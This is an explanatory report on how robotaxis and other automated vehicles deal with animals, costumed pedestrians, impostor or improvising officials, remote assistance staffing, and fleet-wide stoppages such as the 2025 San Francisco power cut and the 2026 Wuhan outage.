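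The same blind spot endangers people. When a Cruise robotaxi dragged a woman along a San Francisco street in 2023, parts of her legs were visible to its sensors, according to Changing Lanes, but the software did not recognise that a person was underneath. Checking for cats under the car would therefore also protect a toddler or someone who has fallen.

### The duck in Austin

In Mountain View, Google's car waited while a woman chased a duck with a broom. On 31 March 2026, a test car from Avride, a smaller driverless car company, killed a duck near Mueller Lake Park in Austin, Texas. In its report to NHTSA (2026), Avride said the duck was lying in the road at 8:07 am in clear weather and that the car "proceeded straight ahead" at 15 mph.

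From 15 mph, a car with a 0.2-second delay can stop in less than five metres, while a human driver needs about 13. The duck did not run out, so the car had enough room to stop unless something hid the duck until the last moment. The software may not have detected the duck, or it may have classified it as something harmless to drive over, like a plastic bag, but Avride has not said which. Software may be designed to drive over bags because a car that stopped for every one would cause other problems.

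Hoodline's *Self-Driving Avride Slams Duck at Mueller Lake as Austin Neighbors Cry Foul* (2026) reports that the car also had a safety operator in the driver's seat. Both the driving system and the operator therefore failed to prevent the collision. People who supervise a car that usually drives well tend to pay less attention, and a duck is small and easy to miss. A resident said that the car never slowed down and had earlier failed to stop at a stop sign. If true, the failure at the stop sign is more worrying, because stop signs are a routine part of driving.

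Avride confirmed a "wildlife collision" to Axios (*Residents say self-driving car killed duck in Mueller*, 2026) and paused testing around the lake. It later told FOX 7 Austin (*Mueller residents upset after self-driving car runs over, kills duck*) that it had given its safety staff more guidance and was evaluating technical solutions. In 2026 NHTSA opened an investigation into 16 crashes of Avride's cars in Dallas and Austin, which involved unsafe lane changes and failures to avoid vehicles or objects in the road.

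### How many animals the cars hit

Wiacek found 144 crashes in which an automated light vehicle ran into something ahead that was not a moving vehicle, 21 of them with a pedestrian or an animal. Percentages in a companion presentation, *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation* (Espeland, 2026), suggest that about 13 of these crashes involved animals, ten with no safety driver on board and three with one. That is just under 1% of all the crashes in the data, which cover four years. The San Francisco Chronicle, cited by Newswav, counted at least 14 animal collisions involving Waymo from mid-2021 to late 2025, including five deaths.

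Ghanamma's *Elon Musk calls Waymo robotaxis ‘pet destroyers’* (2026), a repost of a Daily Mail article, gives a newer count of at least nine Waymo crashes with animals between July 2025 and July 2026. Waymo described the animals in six of these as domestic. The two Waymo counts overlap, so adding them would count KitKat twice.

If Waymo's cars drove an average of 3 million miles a week over that year, nine crashes would be about one per 17 million miles. Newswav cites an estimate that cars hit 5.4 million cats a year. If that figure is for the United States, where people drive more than 3 trillion miles a year, that is about one cat per 600,000 miles. Taken at face value, these figures mean that human drivers hit cats nearly 30 times as often per mile as Waymo's cars hit animals of any kind.

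That gap is too large to trust. The estimate for cats includes unreported collisions, while the Waymo figure includes only those that met NHTSA's criteria. Since June 2025, according to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, companies have had to report minor crashes only if property damage exceeds a threshold, and a car that kills a squirrel may be undamaged. NHTSA also does not adjust its counts for the miles each company drives.

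The individual reports are better evidence of what kinds of collision happen. Changing Lanes argued in 2025 that robotaxis hit animals at low speed, near the kerb and around pickups and drop-offs, and that robotaxis in San Francisco had no documented high-speed collisions with animals. The dog on Toland Street already fitted that pattern poorly, and the deer in Burlingame and the raccoon in Texas do not fit it at all. Sensors under the car would have helped KitKat, but not the animals that ran into the road.

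### Musk's kittens and Waymo's lidar

On 3 October 2026, Tesla moved the closing time of its Austin robotaxi service from 10 pm to 11 pm. Asked why the service could not run later, Elon Musk said the main problem was pets that are hard to see at night. He said Tesla was trying to avoid "grey kittens on grey tarmac in the dark" (Los Angeles Times, *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes*, 2026). About a week later, he called Waymo's cars "pet destroyers" while promoting a Tesla update for detecting animals at night (Price, *Elon Musk calls Waymo cars ‘pet destroyers’*, 2026).

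Musk said that Tesla had solved the problem, but Ghanamma notes that he gave no date for the update and no data on how well it works. Musk's description of the difficulty is reasonable, because Tesla's cars rely on cameras, which need contrast between an animal and the road. Waymo's cars also have lidar, which supplies its own light, so a grey kitten shows up as a bump on a flat surface. OKDIARIO's *El robotaxi de Tesla en Austin ya circula hasta las 23:00* (2026) cites Waymo's claim that its lidar gives a three-dimensional view at any time of day.

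If a lidar's beams are 0.1 degrees apart, about nine of them would hit a cat 25 centimetres tall at 16 metres, the distance a car needs to stop from 30 mph. That should be enough to detect the cat. At 100 metres, only one or two beams would hit it. Lidar loses this advantage once the cat goes under the car. Tesla's collision with the dog in Austin happened just after 1 pm, so darkness is not Tesla's only problem.

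The crash counts are not enough to determine which company is better at avoiding pets. Tesla reported one animal collision in the year that Waymo reported nine, but Tesla's fleet was much smaller, and a safety monitor was in the car. One collision is also too few to estimate a rate reliably. A fleet whose true average was five collisions over the distance it drove would still report one or none about 4% of the time. In the YouTube videos that Tran and colleagues analysed, successful detections were more common than failures for both Tesla and Waymo. But two videos showed Teslas using Full Self-Driving, the company's supervised driver assistance, hitting deer that were standing still at night. Because people choose which videos to upload, the sample can't be used to estimate how often such failures happen.

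### Drive-through parks and restaurants

In drive-through safari parks, animals come up to the cars, and some climb on them. Baboons at Knowsley Safari, near Liverpool, England, are known for pulling off windscreen wipers and trim, and the park has a separate route for visitors who don't want to risk damage to their cars. Such parks generally tell visitors to stay in the car with the windows shut near dangerous animals, and to wait for staff if they break down.

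Several ordinary driving rules work badly in a safari park. A car that waits until nothing is touching it may wait a long time, because a baboon on the bonnet has no reason to leave. If baboons land on one car in ten and stay for five minutes, a single-file road on which every car waits can carry at most about 120 cars an hour. A baboon sitting on a sensor could also make the car stop for safety, which gives the other baboons more time. If the car cannot continue, the company cannot have the passengers change to another one, because getting out next to a lion would be very dangerous.

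Human drivers usually creep forward until the animal gets off. When British law reformers asked about doing this to pedestrians, many people found the idea shocking. Creeping forward is easier to defend with baboons, but the car would need to know that none is under a wheel, and the animals may learn to ignore the car's movement. Tran and colleagues interviewed experts, who thought that how animals get used to such vehicles depends on the species and the setting. They also reviewed a survey of more than 200 dog owners, in which 61% of the dogs reacted neutrally when they first met a delivery robot, but many of those that reacted badly did not get used to it.

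Yellowstone National Park requires visitors to stay at least 25 yards (23 metres) from bison and 100 yards from bears and wolves, but bison often walk along the road between the cars. If engineers made 25 yards a hard rule, a car with a bison coming towards it would have to reverse into the queue behind it. The distance rule exists mainly to stop people approaching the animals, so a car that stays still while a bison walks past acts in line with that purpose.

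Many drive-through restaurant lanes have a kerb or wall on each side, so a car that cannot continue has nowhere to pull over and blocks everyone behind it. An employee leans out to pass food through the window, so a car that does not move when a person is within arm's length would never leave. The car also has to stop in a different place if the customer is in the back seat. The simplest solution is for the rider to press a button when the order is complete, and for the car to then check that no arm is still in the window.

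Robotaxi companies can also leave such places out of their operational design domain. Excluding a restaurant lane is a bigger limitation than excluding a safari park, because customers may expect to use the lane, while few riders need to cross the park.

### How much an animal should count

In 2017 a German government commission published ethical guidelines for automated driving. According to Tran and colleagues' summary, the guidelines require designers to program cars to accept damage to animals or property if this prevents injury to people. The guidelines also acknowledge that the German constitution protects "higher animals". Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving kept this ranking.

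Taken literally, the guidelines go much further than saving a child instead of a dog, which few people would object to. Hard braking always creates some risk of injury to people in the car or behind it, so a strict ranking of people above animals would forbid the car to brake hard for any animal too small to endanger them. Human drivers accept a slight risk of a stiff neck to avoid killing a dog. A rule hierarchy can allow this only if it ignores risks to people below some threshold.

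The ranking also doesn't cover cases where no person is at risk, such as KitKat's death. Waiting would have delayed the passengers but put nobody in danger, so the outcome depended on whether the car ranked a cat above a delay. Suppose a car waits an extra 30 seconds whenever an animal has gone underneath and has not come out, and this happens at one pickup in 10,000. With 1.5 million rides a month in California, that makes 150 waits, or 75 minutes of delay. If one wait in 50 saved a cat, the rule would save three cats a month with 25 minutes of delay for each, which many people would accept even if they cared very little about cats.

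A deeper objection is that a rule grouping animals with property ignores their capacity to suffer, which is the main reason to avoid hitting them. The grouping is common. California's crash report listed the dog that died on Toland Street under property damage. According to Tran and colleagues, ISO 13482, a safety standard for personal care robots, treats animals as "safety-related objects", in effect the same as static obstacles. They also cite the researcher Clara Mancini's warning that AI can harm animals through human-centred bias as well as malfunction.

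Anyone who accepts this objection still has to decide how much each animal counts. British law requires drivers to report hitting a dog, a goat or a pig, but not a cat, which reflects the value of working animals and livestock more than their capacity to suffer. The experts in the study disagreed about what any ranking should be based on. One admitted to valuing a dog's life above a spider's because dogs are cuddly and spiders are creepy. Another asked whether rarity should count, since some species have only a few hundred members left. A third stressed that such categories are value judgements and "not science".

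A planner rarely has to choose between a dog and a spider, so these disagreements have limited practical importance. More often, it has to determine how much to slow down where animals might appear, and slowing down delays the passengers. One expert pointed out that companies could make this trade-off explicit in software, and imagined a button for turning animal avoidance on or off. A rider in a hurry could then save a few minutes by putting someone else's pet at risk, which is a good reason for regulators to set a minimum level of animal avoidance that neither riders nor companies can switch off.

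## People in costumes and people posing as officials

A driverless car should treat a person in a dinosaur costume as a person, not an animal. Its software has to determine whether something is there, whether it is a person, how it will move, and whether it has the authority to direct the car. A dinosaur costume hides much of what makes a person recognisable and makes their movements harder to predict. A police uniform or a road worker's vest suggests that the wearer has authority, but the car should obey only a real officer, not a robber dressed as one.

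### Detecting something without knowing what it is

Lidar can detect an obstacle before software has labelled it. If the beams are 0.1 degrees apart, about 38 rows of them hit a person in a two-metre dinosaur costume at 30 metres. Software can then mark the space as occupied without identifying what is in it, which engineers call class-independent obstacle detection.

According to *Detecting What Matters* (2025), a detector trained on a fixed set of classes may miss an unfamiliar object completely or confidently give it one of the familiar labels. If the software labels a person in a dinosaur costume "bush", the lidar still shows that the space is occupied, and the car will not drive into the person as long as the planner uses that information.

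Some planners fail to avoid objects they don't recognize. In *Fail2Drive*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) tested seven research models on 17 new kinds of scene in the driving simulator CARLA. When unfamiliar objects blocked the lane, the four strongest models scored between 11 and 23 out of 100. One of the four uses lidar, and in one example the obstacle was clearly visible in its lidar data, but the model drew no bounding box around it and failed to avoid it. These were research models in a simulator, so the scores are weak evidence about robotaxis. The results do show that lidar is not enough by itself, because the software must also keep the car out of any occupied space.

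### Why the label still matters

A car that never drives into occupied space can still hit a person who moves into its path. Suppose someone in a costume is standing at a distance w to the side of the path and might move into it at speed u. They would need w/u seconds to get there, and a car travelling at speed v would cover v × w/u metres in that time. If the car can stop within that distance, it can either stop before it reaches the person or get past before they enter its path. With a braking delay t and deceleration a, this gives a maximum speed of

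v = 2a(w/u − t)

With a gap of 1.5 metres, a delay of 0.2 seconds and braking at 7 metres per second squared, the maximum safe speed is about 44 km/h past an adult who walks at 1.4 metres per second and about 15 km/h past a child who runs at 3 metres per second. A stationary object imposes no limit, but a loose inflatable would drift with the wind. A car whose software misclassifies a costumed child as an adult could therefore pass at almost three times the safe speed. If the software classified the child as a shop display, the calculation would not require the car to slow down. Moving over to leave a gap of three metres raises the limit for the running child to 40 km/h.

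At Halloween in 2015, Google's self-driving car project asked employees' children to spend time in costume around its parked cars. One costume, according to IndustryWeek's *Google's Self-Driving Cars Learn to Behave Around Children* (2015), was a papier-mâché planet Jupiter with legs. Waymo's *Making sure our software won’t get spooked by vampires* (2015) explains that the sessions gave the software practice at recognising children of all shapes and sizes. The cars drove more cautiously around children because children may suddenly run across the road and are easily hidden by parked cars. Because the cars at these sessions were parked, the software could learn what costumed children look like but little about how they behave when a car approaches.

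In 2019 Waymo described meeting a group of people dancing in inflatable dinosaur costumes on a street corner in Arizona. Its system detected that "there is something strange going on", and the car proceeded more cautiously. The same general rule of caution had worked for the woman chasing the duck. It also reduces the harm from a wrong label, since a car that has slowed to 15 km/h is moving at a safe speed for a running child, whether or not the software has detected a child inside the costume. Neither account gives a failure rate. Waymo can now also simulate such encounters, and Waymo (2026) shows a simulated pedestrian dressed as a T-rex.

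### How well detectors recognise unusual pedestrians

In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) tested ordinary safety clothing by driving three 2023 cars at 25 mph towards an adult-sized dummy crossing the road in the dark. The table shows how much each car slowed on average with dipped headlights and no street lighting, using figures from IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025).

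| Car | Black clothing | White clothing | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips on limbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 30% | 38% | 53% | 0% |
| Subaru Forester | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Street lighting helped the Honda to detect the dummy in white, but neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed for the dummy in reflective strips under any lighting. The strips were arranged much like those on road workers' outfits. Human drivers quickly recognise the moving strips as a walking person, but Kidd thought the strips had probably confused the cars' sensors. The Subaru hit the dummy in only one run, so engineers can solve the problem.

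AASHTO Journal's *AAA* reports similarly mixed results from 2025 tests of four vehicles by the motoring organisation AAA. At night, high-visibility clothing improved the response in some cases and led to a complete loss of detection in others. Both sets of tests involved emergency braking systems in cars with human drivers, and robotaxis have more sensors. But the results suggest that clothes that make a person obvious to human drivers may not make them obvious to software.

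Visible legs seem to matter a great deal for detecting pedestrians. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) tested pedestrian detectors on partly hidden people. At one confidence setting, hiding lower-body joints raised the share of people missed by an average of about 21 percentage points, compared with 12 for the upper body and 5 for the head. The detectors were also more likely to miss people standing with their legs together, as people waiting to cross often do. In the simulations by Gerstenecker and colleagues, two models were more likely to respond correctly to animals with a human-like structure, such as deer, than to pigs and crocodiles. None of these experiments tested costumes, but they suggest that a child under a bed sheet may be harder to recognise than an adult in a dinosaur costume, which usually has two moving legs.

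Equipment can also cause classification errors. For *PMMA*, Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2026) filmed volunteers with wheelchairs, walkers and canes, then trained seven detectors to sort them into nine categories. The best detector had a mean average precision of 49.5%. This score falls when a detector chooses the wrong category or draws an inaccurate box, as well as when it misses someone, so it doesn't mean that the detector missed half the people. When the researchers accepted looser boxes, the best score was 73.9%. The volunteers were graduate students acting as users of mobility aids, and the camera was on a four-metre pole, so results could differ for real users seen from a car.

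Misclassifying a person may not affect whether the car stops, but it can affect how the car predicts their movement. *Semantic-Drive* (2025) notes that standard detectors often label wheelchair users as pedestrians or cyclists. A planner may predict that a wheelchair user labeled as a cyclist will move faster and keep to the road.

Some clothing has patterns designed to fool camera-based person detectors. In physical tests reported in *AdvTiles* (2026), these patterns usually worked, while ordinary camouflage had almost no effect.

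A costume looks much the same in every video frame, so a detector that misses the person wearing it once will probably miss them again. Extra frames therefore help less than they would if the misses were independent. In that case, a detector that misses a person in 30% of frames would have a 0.3¹⁰ chance, or about six in a million, of missing them ten times in a row. Adding lidar is more useful than adding frames, because lidar fails for different reasons.

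### Pictures of people and signs

Software can also mistake a picture of a person for a real one. John McDermid, a software expert at the University of York who advises the British government on autonomous vehicles, described a driverless car that made an emergency stop for life-size pictures of actors in a film advertisement on the side of a bus. Guessing Headlights' *Waymo Panic-Stopped at a Bus Ad* attributes the stop to Waymo in its headline, but notes in the text that McDermid did not name the company. He did not give a date either, and the film came out in 2015, so the incident may not reflect how current cars behave.

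Lidar should help distinguish actors printed on the side of a bus from real people, because the print is flat and a person standing beside the bus sticks out by perhaps 25 centimetres. It cannot identify a false stop sign this way, since real stop signs are flat too. In 2024 Jason Carr, who makes online videos in Arizona, stood near a road in a T-shirt with a stop sign on it. CarExpert's *How a t-shirt stopped this autonomous car in its tracks* reports that a Waymo stopped completely and drove on once he walked away or hid the shirt. Some viewers objected that the car might have been waiting for a pedestrian, so he repeated the test from the footpath. OECD's *Waymo Robotaxis Tricked by Stop Sign T-Shirt in Arizona* (2024) concludes that the system mistook the shirt for a real traffic signal.

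Road workers and school crossing guards hold up stop signs that are not on the car's map. If engineers programmed the car to ignore any stop sign that is attached to a person or missing from its map, it could kill a child. Stopping briefly for a stop sign on a T-shirt is a much less serious mistake, provided that the car moves off again afterwards.

A picture that makes a blocked road look open is more dangerous. Gerstenecker and colleagues placed a wall across a simulated road, usually with a full-size photograph of a road on it. The four strongest models, including the one with lidar, scored around 100 on the route without the wall and zero with it. One model adjusted its path to follow the road in the photograph. The models also failed when the wall was plain brick, so the photographs were only part of the problem.

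### Whose orders a car should follow

The California DMV's *California Driver's Handbook* tells drivers to obey all orders from police officers and firefighters, "even if they conflict with existing signs, signals, or laws". Drivers must also obey school crossing guards and follow road workers' instructions. In a rule hierarchy, an officer's order therefore ranks above most of the traffic code, which makes a police uniform useful to impostors.

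Human drivers rarely ask to see a badge and instead judge whether someone directing traffic is an official by the person's clothes, equipment and surroundings, and by whether the order makes sense. Someone in a reflective vest beside a row of cones and a digger is probably a road worker, but the same vest is less convincing on an empty street at 2 am. Drivers are easy to fool because anyone can buy a vest, but most people who direct traffic in uniform are genuine, so obeying them usually works.

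Software could reason in the same way. Suppose one in 10,000 people in police uniform who direct a robotaxi is an impostor, and a marked police car is visible behind 90% of real officers but only 10% of impostors. If no police car is visible, the odds that the person is an impostor rise ninefold, but the chance is still only about one in 1,100. A car that refused every order it had some reason to doubt would mostly disobey real police.

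What a person orders the car to do matters more than whether they are a real official. Anyone can stop a robotaxi by standing in front of it, and none of the attackers in the better-documented cases posed as an official, so the car can obey an order to stop without checking who gave it. An order to drive on or turn into another street is riskier, since it could take the riders to a place a robber has chosen. The car can check that the path is clear, but it can't check why someone wants it to go there. An order to unlock the doors or hand over the wheel exposes the riders most, and a real officer can usually wait for a phone call before the car complies.

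The Almanac's *Officer steers wayward Waymo to safety after highway fire* (2025) reports that, after a fire in 2025, a California Highway Patrol officer phoned Waymo's dispatch, which authorised him to take the wheel of one of its cars. He then drove it the wrong way off Interstate 280. That was the right thing to do in this case, but a car should not drive the wrong way on a freeway because a stranger in uniform waves at it. The call protects riders only if Waymo's staff can tell a real officer from an impostor.

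An autonomous car can have trouble obeying even someone who is obviously an official. A video from around January 2025 shows a Waymo that stopped and did not turn left as a construction worker gave it hand signals. Futurism points out that the worker was also pointing a stop sign at the car. A human driver would probably have realised that the worker was waving the car on and had forgotten about the sign, or wound down the window and asked.

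### Authority without a sign

Officers often direct traffic only by where they stand or how they drive. In December 2025, a Waymo drove into the middle of an armed arrest in Los Angeles. InsideEVs' *‘The Passenger With 0 Survival Instinct Refusing To Stop The Car’* describes it passing a suspect who was lying on the ground while officers pointed their guns. The police said this did not affect their operation. The car's detection may have worked correctly, since it hit nobody and stayed out of occupied space, but almost any human driver would have understood from the guns that the street was closed.

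The California Highway Patrol uses traffic breaks to hold vehicles back while crews deal with a hazard ahead. According to Work Truck, an officer switches on the patrol car's rear emergency lights, slows down and weaves across several lanes. The state advises drivers to slow to the officer's speed, keep a safe distance and not try to pass.

On 6 November 2026, officers were running a traffic break on northbound Interstate 280, near San Francisco, when a driverless Waymo tried to pass them. Potter reports in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* that the car edged towards an opening near the patrol cars and hesitated, and an officer swerved into the gap. The Waymo then stayed behind with the other traffic. Jalopnik's *Waymo Encounters Police Blockade And Speeds Right By* describes a faster attempt, and its headline is wrong because the car never got past.

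The accounts also differ on the hazard. Potter says officers were clearing debris, while Jalopnik describes a construction vehicle with workers standing on the freeway. If there were people on the road ahead, the Waymo could have endangered them by getting past the patrol cars. Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break* adds that it was unclear whether anyone was in the Waymo, and that the Highway Patrol had not communicated with the company about the incident.

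A planner that uses only positions and speeds could make this mistake. Suppose a single patrol car takes 20 seconds to weave across the road and back, and blocks the left lane for five of them. The lane looks open for the other 15 seconds, and a car that is 5 metres per second faster needs only six seconds to gain 30 metres and get past. To the planner, the patrol car would be a slow vehicle with a gap beside it, and overtaking would look safe.

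Other rules about emergency vehicles don't help much. The California Vehicle Code, quoted by the City of Irvine, requires drivers to pull over for an approaching emergency vehicle that is sounding a siren and showing a red light visible from 1,000 feet in front. Software can check for both signals, but a driver behind a traffic break sees the patrol car's rear lights, and the officer may not be using a siren. The state's handbook also tells drivers to move over and slow down when they approach a stationary emergency vehicle with flashing lights. If software classified a very slow patrol car as stationary, this rule could lead it to change lanes and pass, which drivers must not do in a traffic break. Waymo has not said publicly whether anything like this happened.

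The other drivers provided a clue by staying back. If each of ten drivers had a 30% chance of using an open lane, the chance that none would use it is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. So when nobody enters an empty lane beside a patrol car with flashing lights, the lane is probably closed. Drivers copy one another, so this evidence is weaker than the calculation suggests, and the first car to arrive has no other drivers to observe. Engineers could also write a rule never to pass a slow-moving patrol car with its emergency lights on. If someone with a fake patrol car exploited that rule on a freeway, the Waymo would be stuck behind it, but so would most human drivers.

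On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its driverless operation there an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. The DMV cited the traffic break and a separate incident in which three Waymos entered a closed construction zone on Route 101. Waymo also paused its freeway service in other states, but its statement mentioned only the construction zones. ABC7's *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* reports a similar incident from before the company recalled thousands of its cars in June. The rider said his car drove through cones and sped up while a patrol car followed, with someone shouting "Stop Waymo".

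*California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Waymo must show its cars can safely deal with construction zones and emergency vehicles before they can return to the state's freeways. The company can rehearse a traffic break on a test track with a few hired drivers and a patrol car. It is harder to test whether the software will recognise the authority of an officer who improvises, like the one who swerved into the gap.

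## Asking a human for help

A person watching the patrol car on Interstate 280 would probably have realised the officer wanted everyone to stay behind it. A remote assistant can make that kind of judgement for the car if the software sends a request and the assistant answers correctly and in time.

### From a question to an answer

Suppose a robotaxi comes up behind a stationary lorry, and its software cannot determine whether the lorry has broken down or is queuing. The car slows or stops and sends camera images and a question to a remote assistance centre. An available worker with the right training looks at the scene, then enters an answer or suggests a path round the lorry. The software checks the response against what the sensors now detect, then follows, delays or rejects it.

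In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they use such staff. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, compared its staff to the dispatchers who advise human truckers. Waymo cited a video in which a car delays following a suggested route because a cyclist is about to enter that route. Waymo added that its software sometimes requests help when it could continue safely on its own, and that the software resolves the vast majority of its requests before anyone answers.

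Remote assistance is easy to confuse with other services. The table follows the division of work in Waymo's passenger safety plan and adds remote driving for comparison.

| Service | What its staff do | Who or what drives the car |
|---|---|---|
| Remote assistance | Answer the software's questions and suggest paths | The software |
| Remote driving | Steer, brake and accelerate from a distance | The remote driver |
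| Rider support | Talk to riders, end trips, call 911 | The software |
| Event response | Handle collisions, police and fire crews | The software, or an officer with Waymo's permission |
| Roadside assistance | Go to the car and retrieve it | A crew member, or a tow truck |

Waymo told Markey that it has never used remote driving. Its staff can prompt a car stopped on a fast road to roll a short distance onto the shoulder at 2 mph, but by February 2026 they had done this only in training. Tesla replied that its staff can do more. They can move a car slightly forwards or backwards, lock or unlock the doors and change the destination. As a last resort, they can drive the car themselves, starting from a standstill and going no faster than 10 mph.

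Remote driving is much more sensitive to delays in the connection. Waymo's median delay is about 150 milliseconds each way for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. If someone abroad were steering a car at 30 mph, it would travel 3.4 metres before the picture arrived, farther while the driver reacted, and another 3.4 metres before the command reached it. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on the companies' answers, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous.

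The report raises the same concern about remote assistance, where it is less convincing because a quarter-second delay makes little difference to a car waiting for an answer, and the car's own software still does the braking.

A wrong answer is more dangerous than a slow one. The companies assured Markey that their software would ignore unsafe advice, but his office points to a federal investigation of a Waymo that relied on incorrect information from a remote worker and illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out. Markey's office asks, but does not establish, whether the worker had a US driving licence. Waymo does not require its staff in the Philippines to have one, but says it trains them in local road rules.

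Software can reject a path that would hit a cyclist because its sensors detect the cyclist. But if it requests help because it cannot determine whether a bus is picking up children, it has much less basis for rejecting a wrong answer.

Remote assistance also can't help if the software doesn't request it. A car that has lost track of a cat underneath it has nothing to prompt a request. Suppose software would misjudge 100 scenes alone, asks for help with 90 of them, and gets the right answer 95% of the time. The car would still handle 14 or 15 scenes wrongly, including the ten where it didn't ask for help. In this example, training the software to detect its own uncertainty would help more than hiring better staff.

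### Seventy people for 3,000 cars

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that, as of 17 February, the company had about 70 remote assistance workers on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. Roughly half worked in Arizona and Michigan, and the rest in two cities in the Philippines. The 70 include the event response team, which works only in the United States.

All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their cars need help, but Waymo's other figures limit how much time its staff could spend on each ride. With 70 people on duty around the clock, Waymo has about 706,000 minutes of staff time a week, and its cars were completing over 400,000 rides a week. That allows at most about 1.8 minutes per ride on average. The true figure must be lower, because Waymo says its staff answer within seconds on average, which they couldn't do if they were all always busy.

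If 3,000 cars each need two minutes of help every eight hours, they create 6,000 minutes of work in a 480-minute shift, which keeps 12 or 13 workers busy on average. A staff of 20 would usually be enough if the cars needed help at unrelated times, because more than 20 would need it at once less than 2% of the time. But if 300 cars ask at the same moment, they create 600 minutes of work. 20 workers would take half an hour to clear it, and the last car in the queue could spend that time in a traffic lane.

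This problem gets worse as the fleet grows. On the same assumptions, a fleet of 20,000 cars, which Waymo reportedly wants by the end of 2027, would keep an average of 83 workers busy. Random peaks in demand are proportionally smaller in a large fleet, so about 103 workers would give the same protection against ordinary peaks. That is 24% more than the average need, compared with 60% more in the smaller fleet, so if a tenth of the cars asked for help at once, clearing the queue would take 39 minutes instead of 30.

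Waymo expects to need fewer workers per car because its software now requests help less often per mile. But many cars can still request help at once when they all encounter the same problem.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but the software sometimes sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was small. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the requests piled up.

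Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission that the first traffic signals failed around noon but that its cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm, the cars' requests for help rose well above their usual volume, and some cars waited at junctions for an answer. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

A queue can appear this suddenly because it grows only when requests arrive faster than staff can answer them. If 70 workers did nothing else and took 20 seconds per answer, they could handle 210 requests a minute. Waymo had 829 cars in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm. If all of them were there at once and each asked for help every five minutes, they would send 166 requests a minute, and nobody would wait long. If each asked every three minutes, they would send 276, and the queue would at first grow by 66 cars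 a minute.

In those 11 hours, Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops in the area that lasted at least two minutes and met the state's definition of a car that cannot proceed without outside help. SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority, wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but this seems to confuse stops with cars. The count includes some stops that were unrelated to dark signals, such as waiting behind another stationary vehicle. More than 96% of the 1,593 stops ended with the car driving on by itself.

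The remaining stops were still serious. People had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand, according to SFCTA, and at least three robotaxis directly hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on the way to two fires, including the one at the substation. City officials complained that Waymo had taken almost an hour to respond in one case. At a hearing in March 2026, the company apologised but declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic or when it would have enough capacity to respond faster.

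Fortune (2025) quotes Koopman as calling the stoppage an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Waymo kept carrying passengers for almost an hour after the requests surged, which supports his view. But engineers had also designed the software to send a separate confirmation request at each junction, even when hundreds of cars faced the same power cut.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests for help, and staff can now mark a whole area as blacked out so that cars there send fewer. This shortens the queue by leaving more decisions to the software. That is reasonable for dark signals, which the cars usually handled well, but it would be riskier for a hazard that the software often misjudges.

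Some robotaxis also blocked one another. Stanford CIS points out that staff may have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each request separately. If four cars are stuck in a line, for example, staff can't free the last one until the first has moved.

A worse emergency could cut the connection altogether. The power cut also knocked out mobile networks. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warns that an earthquake, flood or fire could leave hundreds of robotaxis frozen in the road. Waymo, Zoox and Aurora say their vehicles can pull over safely without a connection. That protects the people in one car on an ordinary day, but there may be nowhere to pull over when traffic has stopped across a city.

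### The shutdown in Wuhan

On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 of Baidu's robotaxis stopped in the Chinese city of Wuhan. Police gave a "system malfunction" as the preliminary cause, without details, and reported no injuries. The Los Angeles Times article *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* describes a passenger whose screen showed a message that staff would arrive in five minutes. Nobody came, so the passenger pressed an SOS button, heard that staff were on their way, and eventually got out without help. Others were afraid to leave because their cars had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides.

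In San Francisco, most of the stopped cars could still drive and were waiting for remote workers to answer, so more workers would have shortened the delay. If the police account of Wuhan is right, the driving system had failed there, so remote advice could not have moved the cars and Baidu needed crews on the road. If a crew takes half an hour to reach and move each car, ten crews need five hours to clear 100 cars. A company could hire more crews, but it would rarely use them, since a failure that stops a whole fleet should be very uncommon.

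Someone responded to the SOS button, but the passenger still had to decide whether to get out, which is much harder on a ring road than on a quiet street. If a car cannot continue, Waymo tells riders to stay seated with their belts on, but lets them leave if they think it best.

### The attacker and the gun

Griffith reports that remote staff did not get Doug Fulop away from his attacker in January 2026, because Waymo would not direct the car to drive away while someone was standing nearby.

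In September 2026, Waymo detected a gun in a car with two young riders, pulled the car over and alerted emergency services. The Los Angeles Times does not report whether software or a person spotted the gun.

The seriousness of the danger does not explain the difference. Fulop's attacker was threatening to kill people, while there is no report that the two young riders had threatened anyone.

A better explanation is that Waymo has authority over its riders. Its terms of service ban weapons. Under its safety plan, staff who see a possible crime by a rider are supposed to end the trip, let the car pull over somewhere safe and call 911. A stranger in the street hasn't agreed to Waymo's terms and isn't on a trip that staff could end. This explains why Waymo has separate procedures for riders and strangers, but not why its staff would leave a car beside an attacker.

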